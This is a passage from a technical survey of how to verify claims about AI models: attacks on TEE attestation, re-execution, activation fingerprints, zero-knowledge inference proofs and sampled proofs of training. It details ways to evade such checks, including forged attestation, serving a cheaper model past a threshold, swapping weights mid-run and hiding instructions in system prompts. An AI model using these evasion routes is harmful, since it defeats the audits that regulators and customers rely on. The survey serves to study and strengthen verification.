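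The most worrying result for AI is that Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, without any protection. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. A provider could do the same to serve a cheap model while showing customers evidence that a protected GPU was running the advertised one.

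The vendors don't regard these attacks as flaws they need to fix. Intel maintained in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional memory-integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and told anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

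This position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and it has little reason to attack its customers by tampering with the hardware they use. The position is much less reasonable when a regulator wants to check a developer that owns its data centre, or a state wants to check a rival, because the guards then work for the prover. The $1,000 price of an interposer won't deter someone planning to break a compute limit with a $100 million training run.

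### Later fixes and later attacks

Most of the fixes since then try to establish where the chip is. Some services now accept only processors that they know are in secure buildings. Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this the most important near-term development, but Intel hadn't yet released the tools when the post appeared. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE users, sends human witnesses to confirm who holds a machine, which works but is slow. An endorsement signed by the developer itself gives a regulator no extra assurance, so someone independent has to sign it.

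The post also raises a problem that endorsements can't solve. Its author suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for the chips they make, and that a government could order them to hand over keys for particular machines. He admits that this is speculative, but a state can refuse to rely on chips designed in a rival's territory even without proof that the keys have leaked.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an attack on DDR5 that makes writes to memory disappear. The processor cannot tell whether its encrypted memory is current, so it reads old data as if it were new. The attack uses a board that costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), and requires control of the server's software as well as brief physical access. On Intel TDX, the researchers overwrote the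 measurement of a virtual machine so that a malicious one could pass as trusted. The effect on AMD was more limited. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies again answered that physical attacks fall outside their threat models.

Some attacks can forge attestation reports using only software, without physical access to the hardware. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious host forge AMD's reports with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's threat model covers a malicious host, so it released firmware updates. Five months later, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack on Infinity Fabric, the chip's internal routing system, that also forges reports.

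Even with a genuine report from a genuine chip, a customer may not know who is receiving the data. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None of them prevented an attack in which the customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected systems include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

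### Running the computation again

A second party can avoid trusting the first party's chips by repeating the work on its own chips. In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to several parties and accepts the result if they all agree. If two disagree, they search for the first point where their results differ. For a training run of a million steps, they compare hashes of the model halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Twenty rounds narrow a million steps to one, and a referee can then settle the dispute by repeating a tiny part of the work.

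*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, applies this to machine learning and narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within the step. The guarantee requires at least one honest trainer. The trainers must also be unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they all rented the same data centre. If they all make the same mistake, there is no dispute, so the referee does not check the result.

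Optimistic schemes save money by having one party do the work and letting others challenge it. *AZR* (Virani, 2026), which proposes matching the verification method to each query's risk, points out that at least one honest challenger must stay online and have a reason to check throughout the dispute period. On Optimism, a blockchain network, this period is seven days. A successful challenge late in that period does little for a customer who acted on the answer immediately.

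Checking a model's answers by sampling takes far less computation than repeating a training run. If a provider cheats on 1% of answers and an auditor reruns 500 chosen at random, the auditor has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of missing every false one. The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Whoever repeats the computation needs the weights, and for training also the data. Few developers would give their weights to one competitor, let alone several. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the general point that adding operators strengthens integrity, because a single honest one can spot a discrepancy, but weakens confidentiality, because any of them could leak the secret.

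### Why honest GPUs disagree

Re-execution is also harder because two GPUs can run the same computation correctly and get different results. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

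A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling at once. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then be entirely different. In training, each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the differences build up.

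Changing a single bit changes the whole hash, so two honest trainers could end up in a dispute at the first step. The auditor could tolerate small differences, but a provider that secretly runs the model at lower precision also produces them.

*Verde* solves this with RepOps, a library that makes the computation deterministic by fixing the order of the operations. This gives up some of the speed of chip-specific software. In their 2024 work on optimistic verifiable training, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead have the trainer compute at higher precision than it needs and then round, which removes most discrepancies. Two GPUs might still round a value in opposite directions if it lies very close to a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded these few values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

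### Fingerprints of activations and outputs

Fingerprint methods accept differences between two runs of a model if they are small enough to come from using different GPUs. With TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025, the provider sends its answer along with a compressed record of the largest activations in the model's last layer. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations with that record. Because the checker already has the whole answer, it can process all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one.

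DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published later in 2025, can work from the tokens alone. The provider and the checker use the same random seed for choosing tokens, so an honest provider's choices should nearly always match the checker's. A provider running a compressed version of the model will match less often, and the difference can become obvious over a few hundred tokens.

These methods are practical, and for an open-weight model they may be all a customer needs, but they are much weaker than a proof. The checker has to set a threshold, and making it stricter reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. A provider who knows the threshold can look for the least computation that still passes. The checker also needs the weights, so for a closed model it would have to be an auditor the developer trusts with them.

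### Combining a proof with a TEE

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the threshold because the circuit uses exact arithmetic, in which the order of a sum doesn't matter. The provider's GPU is still inexact, however, and Virani notes that if the prover rounds differently from the circuit, the verifier will reject a reasonable answer. The parties have to agree on the rounding rules before the first query.

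A developer can also run the prover inside a TEE. The TEE protects the weights from other software on the machine and, to some extent, from the machine's owner, while the proof protects the verifier from false claims by anyone who controls the machine. If someone extracts the chip's keys, the weights may leak, but a false statement still won't pass. If the verifier relied on attestation alone, the attacker could also use those keys to forge the attestation.

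## Proofs that an answer came from a particular model

An inference proof makes a narrow claim: the model behind this commitment, given this input, produces this output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which presents a proof system for language models, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here W stands for the committed weights, x for the prompt, y for the reply and r for a random seed that the provider didn't choose. F is the exact procedure, including every rounding step, that computes y from W, x and r. The customer knows everything except W. If the statement leaves anything unspecified, the provider can choose it to its own advantage.

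### One query, step by step

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes how a provider could prove that an answer came from a model like GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters arranged in 12 blocks, each containing several layers.

Before serving anyone, the provider commits to the model's weights. It hashes them in pieces, then hashes the hashes together until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the provider show later that one layer's weights belong to the commitment without opening the rest. The provider commits only once per model, but this can be slow. Liang and colleagues, whose system handles claims about training, needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

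When a prompt arrives, the provider runs the model, saves the activations that pass from block to block, and commits to each set. It then makes 14 proofs, with one for turning the text into numbers, one for each block, and one for turning the last activations into scores for the next token. Each proof shows that the step's input matches one commitment, that its weights belong to the published tree, and that applying those weights to the input gives the output in the next commitment. Neighbouring proofs share a commitment, so the provider can't swap the activations between them. Once the commitments exist, the provider can make all 14 proofs in parallel.

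The customer's software first confirms that the tree's root is the one announced for the advertised model. It then verifies the 14 proofs and checks that the final commitment matches the output it received. If any check fails, it rejects the answer.

A chatbot makes one such pass for every token it writes, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. As with TOPLOC, a single pass over the finished text covers every position, which avoids the repeated work of proving each pass separately. The proof can then compare each token with the scores from the position just before it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) separates recent systems that prove a whole reply this way from older ones, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, that prove one pass. A proof of one pass doesn't by itself show how the provider picked the tokens.

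### Fixing the randomness

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it draws one at random. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "perhaps" 0.1, the software lays these probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. A draw of 0.72 falls between 0.6 and 0.9, the stretch assigned to "no", so the model writes "no".

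If the statement doesn't fix that number, the provider can prove only that "no" was possible, which is true of almost any token. The provider could also rerun the model until it got a reply it liked. If a shopping assistant recommends a sponsor's product one time in ten, the provider would need about ten attempts to get that recommendation, and the proof of the chosen reply would still be valid.

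Solberg's system therefore derives the seed from a nonce, a one-time random value that the customer sends with the prompt. The proof then covers every draw. This protects the customer, but the customer could search for a seed that produces an embarrassing reply. If a third party has to judge the result, the provider can commit to a secret random value beforehand and compute the seed by hashing that value with the customer's nonce. Neither side can then control the outcome, as long as the provider must answer every nonce it receives.

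The model also decides when to stop generating. A provider that charges a flat fee saves money by cutting replies short, and each token of a truncated reply is still correct. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the statement to be proved. According to Solberg, FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does not, so a truncated reply passes as a complete but shorter one.

### What the systems have measured

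Researchers have gone from proving GPT-2 to proving models with tens of billions of parameters, but their measurements cover different amounts of work.

zkLLM, from 2024, showed that language models of a serious size were within reach. It needed 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues. For Llama-2-7B, a model of about half that size, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388.3 seconds of proving, a proof of 183 kB and 2.36 seconds of verification.

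zkGPT followed in 2025 and concentrated on GPT-2. Xia and colleagues list its published time as 21.8 seconds, apparently for 32 tokens. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, reran it on 64 tokens and measured 147.7 seconds on a 192-core server. Doubling the text explains only part of the difference. Sanjaya and colleagues count the time spent committing to the weights, which may explain some more, but a sevenfold gap is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers.

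They also found that zkGPT gains little from more threads. It took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and 147.7 with 192, because it builds one large proof and spends its time waiting for memory. It used 240.5 GB of memory to prove a model whose weights fit in less than 1 GB. zkComposer splits the same proof at the boundaries between blocks, which cut the time to 30.6 seconds. Making the 12 parts one after another took 288.5 seconds but used only 31.9 GB of memory.

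ZKTorch, also from 2025, has the broadest coverage. Chen and colleagues found that the models in the edge category of MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, use only 61 distinct operations, and they built proofs for each operation. They claim end-to-end proofs of every model in that category on a single server. They estimate that a general-purpose system could take hundreds of hours to prove one answer from Llama-2-7B. They present ZKTorch's own performance mainly in relative terms, as the sixfold speed-up from parallel folding and proofs at least three times smaller than those of specialised systems.

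NanoZK's figures need the most caution. Wang measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one block took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. For GPT-2, which has a width of 768, the figures of 68 seconds per block and about 14 minutes for 12 blocks are projections for a GPU. Wang also reports that proving the feed-forward part of a block takes about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768. This is surprising because that part of a GPT-2 block has about 4.7 million weights, while the circuit has a fixed 131,072 rows.

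Solberg reports the strongest result among those with full measurements. Solberg used one graphics card to prove the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though on a much newer card.

| System and workload | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Verification | What the figures cover |
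|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13B model, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.36 s for the 7B model | One full pass |
| zkGPT, GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192-core server | 147.7 s | 109 KB | 0.33 s | One full pass |
| zkComposer, GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192-core server | 30.6 s | 269 KB | 0.27 s | One full pass |
| NanoZK, width 128 | One CPU | 94.2 s | About 6 KB | About 1.8 s | One block of a model |
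| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | A whole reply, with sampling and stopping, but no zero knowledge |

In exchange for its speed, Sable produces a proof that is hundreds of times larger than zkLLM's (last row) and isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the numbers inside the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits open-weight models and auditors with a fast connection. Solberg plans to wrap the proof in a second, zero-knowledge proof that the first one passed, but only parts of that system exist.

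FlashProve does hide the weights, and at a much larger scale. Solberg reports that it proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. Each proof is about 18.8 MB. The system handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, or roughly nine seconds for each 1,024-token stretch of text. By default, it checks only the token that follows the stretch. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard than whether each token was the model's top choice. Solberg is describing a competing system, so the comparison warrants some caution.

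### The cost relative to ordinary inference

Sanjaya and colleagues timed both the proof and the ordinary computation on one machine, which allows a fair ratio. GPT-2 processed the 64 tokens in 94.55 milliseconds, and zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove it:

147.7 / 0.09455 ≈ 1,560

With zkComposer, the ratio falls to about 320. Solberg puts the ratio for Sable at 41 to 50, measured against a purpose-built engine that runs the same whole-number version of the model. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which implies that the computation costs about 0.15 cents.

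Some of this overhead comes from the hardware. Xia and colleagues point out that AI chips have units built for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs need numbers of 31 to 256 bits, which mostly go through the chip's ordinary integer units. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For a 16,384-token sequence, Solberg's system commits to about 600 billion numbers, nearly 20 for each weight in the model.

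Proving requests in batches takes less time per request because the prover can share work on the weights among them. Sable proves four 4,096-token sequences together in 253 seconds, or about 63 seconds each, compared with 92.5 seconds for a single sequence proved alone.

Verification also takes less work if it checks only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to all the activations and then opening only those along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds but leaves most of the computation unchecked. Wang suggests verifying only the blocks that influence the output most, since verifying a GPT-2-sized model in full would take about six minutes on one thread. Wang acknowledges that this is weaker because a provider that tampers only with unchecked blocks won't be caught.

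### The proof is about a fixed-point copy

According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), most deployments of machine-learning proofs cover a rounded, or fixed-point, copy of the model rather than the floating-point original, which loses some fidelity. *TAO* (2025) describes proving ordinary 32-bit GPU code at scale as impractical and proposes accepting any result within a calculated tolerance instead. This approach has the same threshold problem as statistical fingerprints.

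If the provider serves the floating-point model but proves the fixed-point copy, their outputs can differ. A classifier that gives a photo a 98% probability of showing a cat will produce the same label either way, but rounding might change a loan decision close to the cut-off or the text of a long reply. The provider then can't prove the output it sent, even though it did nothing wrong.

Solberg avoids this by having the provider serve the whole-number model itself. The customer then gets exactly the reply that the proof covers, though from a model slightly different from the original. For an open-weight model, anyone can repeat the conversion and check that the commitment matches. For a closed model, outsiders have to take the word of the provider, or of an auditor with access, that the committed numbers are a faithful conversion.

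One main measure of the loss is how often the two versions rank the same token highest. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found agreement at 86.3% of positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If disagreements occurred independently, only about 23% of ten-token stretches would match throughout (0.863^10). Another is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The perplexity of Sable's version was 8.3% higher than the original's.

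The third is performance on tasks, where the loss looks much smaller. On two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg's versions stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Many of the changed tokens were probably near-ties between reasonable wordings. The task scores matter most to a customer who wants a competent answer, while the 86.3% figure matters most to an auditor who has to reproduce a particular reply.

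Wang reports a change in perplexity below 10^−4, but the test measures only the effect of replacing non-linear functions with lookup tables, and the largest model tested had 1.1 billion parameters.

Using whole numbers also creates a risk, because arithmetic in a finite field wraps around. In the earlier example with arithmetic modulo 97, a false lookup added the term 1/(β+9) to one side of the equation. A prover who repeats that lookup 97 times adds 97/(β+9), which is zero modulo 97, so the check doesn't detect the false lookups. Solberg uses a field of about 2.1 billion elements, which makes proving fast, but the 16,384-token proof involves about 700 billion table lookups, enough to allow the same attack. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than the field and checks each group separately. Similar limits keep the sums inside each layer from wrapping.

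### Proving a benchmark score

To prove a committed model's benchmark score, the developer makes an inference proof for each question and another proof that the scoring program counted the correct answers properly. South and colleagues proposed such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) treats that paper as foundational.

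Evaluation suits slow proofs unusually well because nobody is waiting for a reply and the developer only has to do it once per model. At Sable's speed and price, a test of 1,000 questions of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one graphics card and cost about $64. A closed model would need a zero-knowledge system, but even ten times that price would be trivial compared with the cost of training.

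Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions. For essays or computer code, developers often use a second model as the judge, so the proof must also cover the judge and its instructions. If the developer sees the questions before committing to the weights, it can train on them, so the auditor should reveal them only after the developer has committed. A developer that commits to 20 versions of a model can publish the best score and leave out the rest, unless the rules make it declare all 20.

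The score also applies only to the version of the model used in the proof. If a developer proves the score of a fixed-point copy and then serves the floating-point original, the proof does not establish the score of the model being served, even though the two are closely related.

No large provider does any of this yet. Amazon, OpenAI and Google have all offered tools that run evaluations and report the results, but Ansari found that none of them signs the results cryptographically, let alone proves them.

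### What one proved answer leaves out

A proof covers one answer and doesn't show that the answer is good. Proving every reply at 40 times the cost isn't realistic, but if the model is deterministic, the provider can prove only a sample. It sends each reply immediately, with a commitment to the prompt, seed and reply, and an auditor later picks some replies at random and demands proofs. The provider can rebuild the whole witness from the weights, prompt and seed, so it doesn't need to store the activations.

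The model's input includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that providers usually place before the customer's message. If the statement being proved mentions only the customer's message, an honest provider that uses a system prompt can't prove its reply. If the statement allows a hidden prefix, that prefix could contain instructions to favour a sponsor or keep answers short, and the proof would still pass. The provider can commit to the prefix, which shows that everyone gets the same one, but someone still has to read it to check for such instructions.

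Filters that run after the model has finished raise a similar problem. All four providers in Ansari's study run or sell software that inspects outputs and blocks some of them. When a filter replaces a reply with a refusal, the customer receives text that the model never wrote. A proof could cover the filter too, but the provider would have to put the filter into the circuit and commit to its rules. When web searches or other tools feed text to the model, a proof can show what the model did with that text, but not that the tool returned it.

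### Readiness for commercial use

In September 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing deployed AI models. The commercial evidence came from documents dated 22 May from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. None of the four offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Ansari classed the method as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, because its overhead was "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability".

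That timescale now looks rather long. Solberg's paper appeared two months later with an overhead below 50, and FlashProve comes from one of the four companies that Ansari examined. Xia and colleagues also list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove 53 tokens per second from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, on one H100. The claim comes from the company's own blog, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. It is at least plausible, since Solberg's figures imply 44 tokens per second for a model of similar size.

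Ansari found that nobody sells such proofs for a leading commercial model, which is consistent with these results because they still come from research systems and a vendor's claim. Spot checks and proofs of benchmark scores now look practical for models of around 30 billion parameters, but proving every chatbot reply does not, particularly when hardware attestation adds an overhead of a few per cent. Overhead can't be the whole reason for the providers' reluctance, though, because Ansari found that none of the four offered even hardware attestation through its model API, although the technology was already in production elsewhere.

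## Proofs about how a model was trained

An inference proof starts from finished weights and can't show where they came from. The developer might have trained them as declared, used twice the declared amount of data, or copied them from a rival, and its inference proofs would pass in every case. A regulator who wants to know how much computation went into a model needs a proof about the training.

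A proof of training can show one of three things: that every step of the run followed the declared procedure, that a random sample of steps did, or only that the finished model reaches a certain score. These proofs require vastly different amounts of computation, and only the first kind rules out cheating in even one step.

### Inside a training step

A training step adjusts the weights so that the model does slightly better on a small batch of examples. Suppose a model predicts y = wx with a single weight w = 2, and the batch is one example with x = 3 and a correct answer of 5.

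- The forward pass computes the prediction, 2 × 3 = 6, which is 1 too high.
- The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss (here half the square of the error) rises as w rises. It is the error times x, or 1 × 3 = 3.
- The optimiser moves w a small way against the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

The model now predicts 5.1, which is closer to 5. A proof of this step shows that the committed new weight follows from the committed old weight and the committed example.

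In a real network, each layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W to get Y. If G holds the gradient for every entry of Y, the backward pass needs two more products. XᵀG is the gradient for the weights (ᵀ means swapping rows and columns), and GWᵀ carries the gradient down to the layer below. Sumcheck works on all three products. Each takes one multiplication and one addition per weight and token, so the three together give the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token.

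Non-linear functions need constraints in both the forward and backward passes. ReLU lets the gradient through where its input was positive and blocks it where the input was negative. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has the prover write each input z in binary, including a digit b that is 1 when z is negative. The output is (1 − b)·z, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same factor, 1 − b. The prover must also show that b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Without that constraint, the prover could scale the gradient arbitrarily by setting b to some other number.

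Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight and uses a square root and a division in each update. The commitment has to cover these averages too, because a prover who could choose them freely could manipulate the weight updates.

### Proving every step

Practical proofs of training began with very small models. In 2023 Sanjam Garg and six colleagues proved the training of logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), by one of the seven, reports an overhead of about 4,000 times for a 4 GB dataset, with a proof less than a tenth the size of the data. Policharla's example is a model that sets health insurance premiums. US law lets insurers consider only a few factors, such as age,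 location and tobacco use. An insurer could prove statistical properties of its dataset and then prove that the model came from that dataset, without showing the data to anyone. These proofs wouldn't establish whether the model is fair, because age and location can stand in for sex and race, as Policharla points out.

Sun and colleagues then built a prover for neural networks. It commits to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU, so the proof of one layer no longer depends on the proof of the next. The prover can therefore stack matching tables from many layers and training steps into one larger table and run sumcheck on them together. Stacking N products adds about log N to the length of that part of the proof, whereas proving them separately would make it N times as long. For an eight-layer image network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64, the prover took less than a second per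 training step.

The two sides must still agree on the number of steps in advance, and verification takes longer as the stack grows. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) removes both restrictions with recursion. After each step, its system, Kaizen, proves that the step was correct and that the proof of the earlier steps passed verification. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run so far. For VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, each step on a batch of 16 took 15 minutes to prove. The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the run was.

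At Kaizen's 15 minutes per step, proving one pass through 50,000 images (3,125 steps) would take about 33 days. The gap between that speed and zkDL's one second makes Kaizen look worse than it is, because zkDL doesn't attempt recursion and the two networks differ.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies training proofs to large language models by proving fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a task. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights W, the model might use W + BA, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Training then changes 65,536 numbers rather than 16.8 million. The gradient must still pass back through every frozen layer, but training doesn't require the gradient for W itself, which removes one of the three large matrix products.

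The preprint *VeriLoRA* (2025) splits each training step into forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, and proves all three. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving a step takes it about 250 seconds on one A100 GPU for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take about three days, which some customers might accept.

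| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s, after 3,690 s of committing | The whole training |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 h | The whole training, with a privacy guarantee |
| zkDL | Eight-layer image network | 10 million | Under 1 s | One step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10 million | About 15 min | One step, with recursion |
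| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B | 13 billion | About 250 s | One fine-tuning step |

The figures for logistic regression come from Liang and colleagues, who reran Garg's system on their own hardware and took the other figure from its paper. Confidential-DPproof (2024) proves that training limited how much any one person's data could affect the model. Its verifier has to stay online for the full 100 hours.

None of these systems works at anything near the scale of a frontier model's pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns from trillions of tokens. They also prove training in whole-number arithmetic, and the results differ more from those of a real floating-point run with each step. A developer could avoid this mismatch by training the real model in whole numbers too, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no frontier model currently uses 8-bit integers for all of its pre-training.

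### Proving a random sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer first commit to a record of the training run, then prove only the parts that an auditor picks at random. They target pre-training of a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

Before the run, the developer publishes

h = Hash(Hash(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(W₀))

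where R is the root of a Merkle tree and W₀ stands for the initial weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, the optimiser and the random seed that determines which examples go into which batch. The auditor sees only its hash. Fixing the seed is essential, because a developer who could choose the batches along the way could steer the model with a favourable selection of perfectly genuine examples.

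The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof. It shows that the developer holds the data and initial weights it committed to and that its machines can run the procedure in the specification, but it doesn't cover any later step.

At each training step, the developer publishes a hash of the new weights and six hashes per layer, which cover the layer's input and output and the main values inside its attention mechanism. These hashes form a chain in which every entry depends on the one before, so the developer can't revise an earlier step without detection. Meanwhile, the auditor has committed to a secret random seed. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs its last entry and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.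 The seed stays secret until then because a developer who knew it could cheat on everything that won't be checked.

To answer a challenge, the developer loads the saved weights for that step, reruns the step on its GPUs and gives the requested values to a zkVM. The guest program checks that each value belongs to a published hash and that the values follow from one another as the specification requires, but it doesn't run the training step. Separately, a network tap links the hashes to traffic between real machines.

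### Constraints for floating-point numbers

Unusually, the design proves the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed. It therefore can't use Freivalds' check, which compares A(Br) with Cr. The two sides add up the same numbers in different orders, so they round differently, and an honestly computed product would fail. The guest program instead recomputes single entries of the product, adding in the same order as the GPU and rounding wherever the GPU rounded.

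Training commonly uses BF16, a 16-bit format that stores a number as a sign, a power of two and a fraction. To prove that 12 × 0.625 = 7.5, the circuit splits 12 into 1.5 × 2³ and 0.625 into 1.25 × 2⁻¹. It represents the fractions as 192/128 and 160/128, multiplies 192 by 160, and adds the exponents 3 and −1. The result is 30,720/16,384 × 2², or 1.875 × 4 = 7.5. Adding this product to a running total in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, requires further constraints to align the exponents and check the rounding.

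Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. A zkVM would need around 1,000 processor cycles to emulate the same operation in software, so they add precompiles, which are circuits built into the zkVM for specific operations. Activation functions are easy to handle because the BF16 number format is short enough for a lookup table to cover every possible input in 65,536 rows.

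In a typical matrix product from the 405B model, each entry is a sum of 16,384 terms and takes about 1.5 million constraints to check. Checking every entry of a 2,048 by 16,384 result would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints, or 14 hours at the assumed combined speed of 10⁹ constraints per second on 1,024 GPUs. Checking 4,605 random entries takes about seven seconds. A training step has more than 2,600 matrix products of various sizes, so the design depends on sampling.

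### What sampling catches

If a fraction f of the entries in a table are wrong and the auditor checks k random ones, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is

(1 − f)^k

The default in the design is k = 4,605.

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance of missing them with k = 4,605 | Samples needed to reduce that chance to 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10⁻²¹¹ | 437 |
| 1% | About 10⁻²⁰ | 4,605 |
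| 0.1% | 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | 63% | About 460,500 |

A check that is almost certain to catch deviations in 1% of a table's entries will usually miss deviations in 0.01% of them. In a table of 2,048 by 16,384 entries, 0.01% is still more than 3,300 numbers. Protection is also weaker for the attention mechanism, where each sample requires more computation and the design takes only 500. With 500 samples, a 1% deviation has a 0.7% chance of going undetected.

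An auditor who samples entries can miss an error. If the developer alters one activation and then computes everything after it correctly, all the later values are consistent with the altered one, and only a check of that activation will fail. Sumcheck doesn't have this weakness, because every entry of a table contributes to the table's value at the random point.

Repeating a challenge helps when the deviation recurs across steps. If the developer alters 0.01% of the same table at every step, ten challenges at different steps reduce the chance of escaping detection from 63% to 1%, and a hundred reduce it to about 10⁻²⁰. If the developer cheats at only one step, challenges to other steps won't detect it.

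The formula also applies to the steps themselves. If 1% of steps are bad and the auditor checks 1,000 of them thoroughly, the chance of missing every bad one is 0.99^1,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is far higher than the 2^−127 error of a full cryptographic proof, but low enough to deter most people. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is bad, 1,000 thorough checks would find it just 1% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and call their scheme "detection-grade".

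A developer could do serious damage by cheating at only one step. They could train a different model elsewhere, swap in its weights between two steps and then continue training honestly. Every later step would pass verification because it would follow correctly from the swapped weights.

The proposed schedule for a run of 100,000 steps includes only 10 full-step challenges, which would have a 0.01% chance of hitting a single bad step. Another 10,000 challenges check one operation each, so most of those that landed on the bad step would miss the faulty part. To have a 99% chance of checking the bad step in full, the developer would need to prove 99,000 steps at about $14,000 each, or about $1.4 billion for a training run that cost $100 million.

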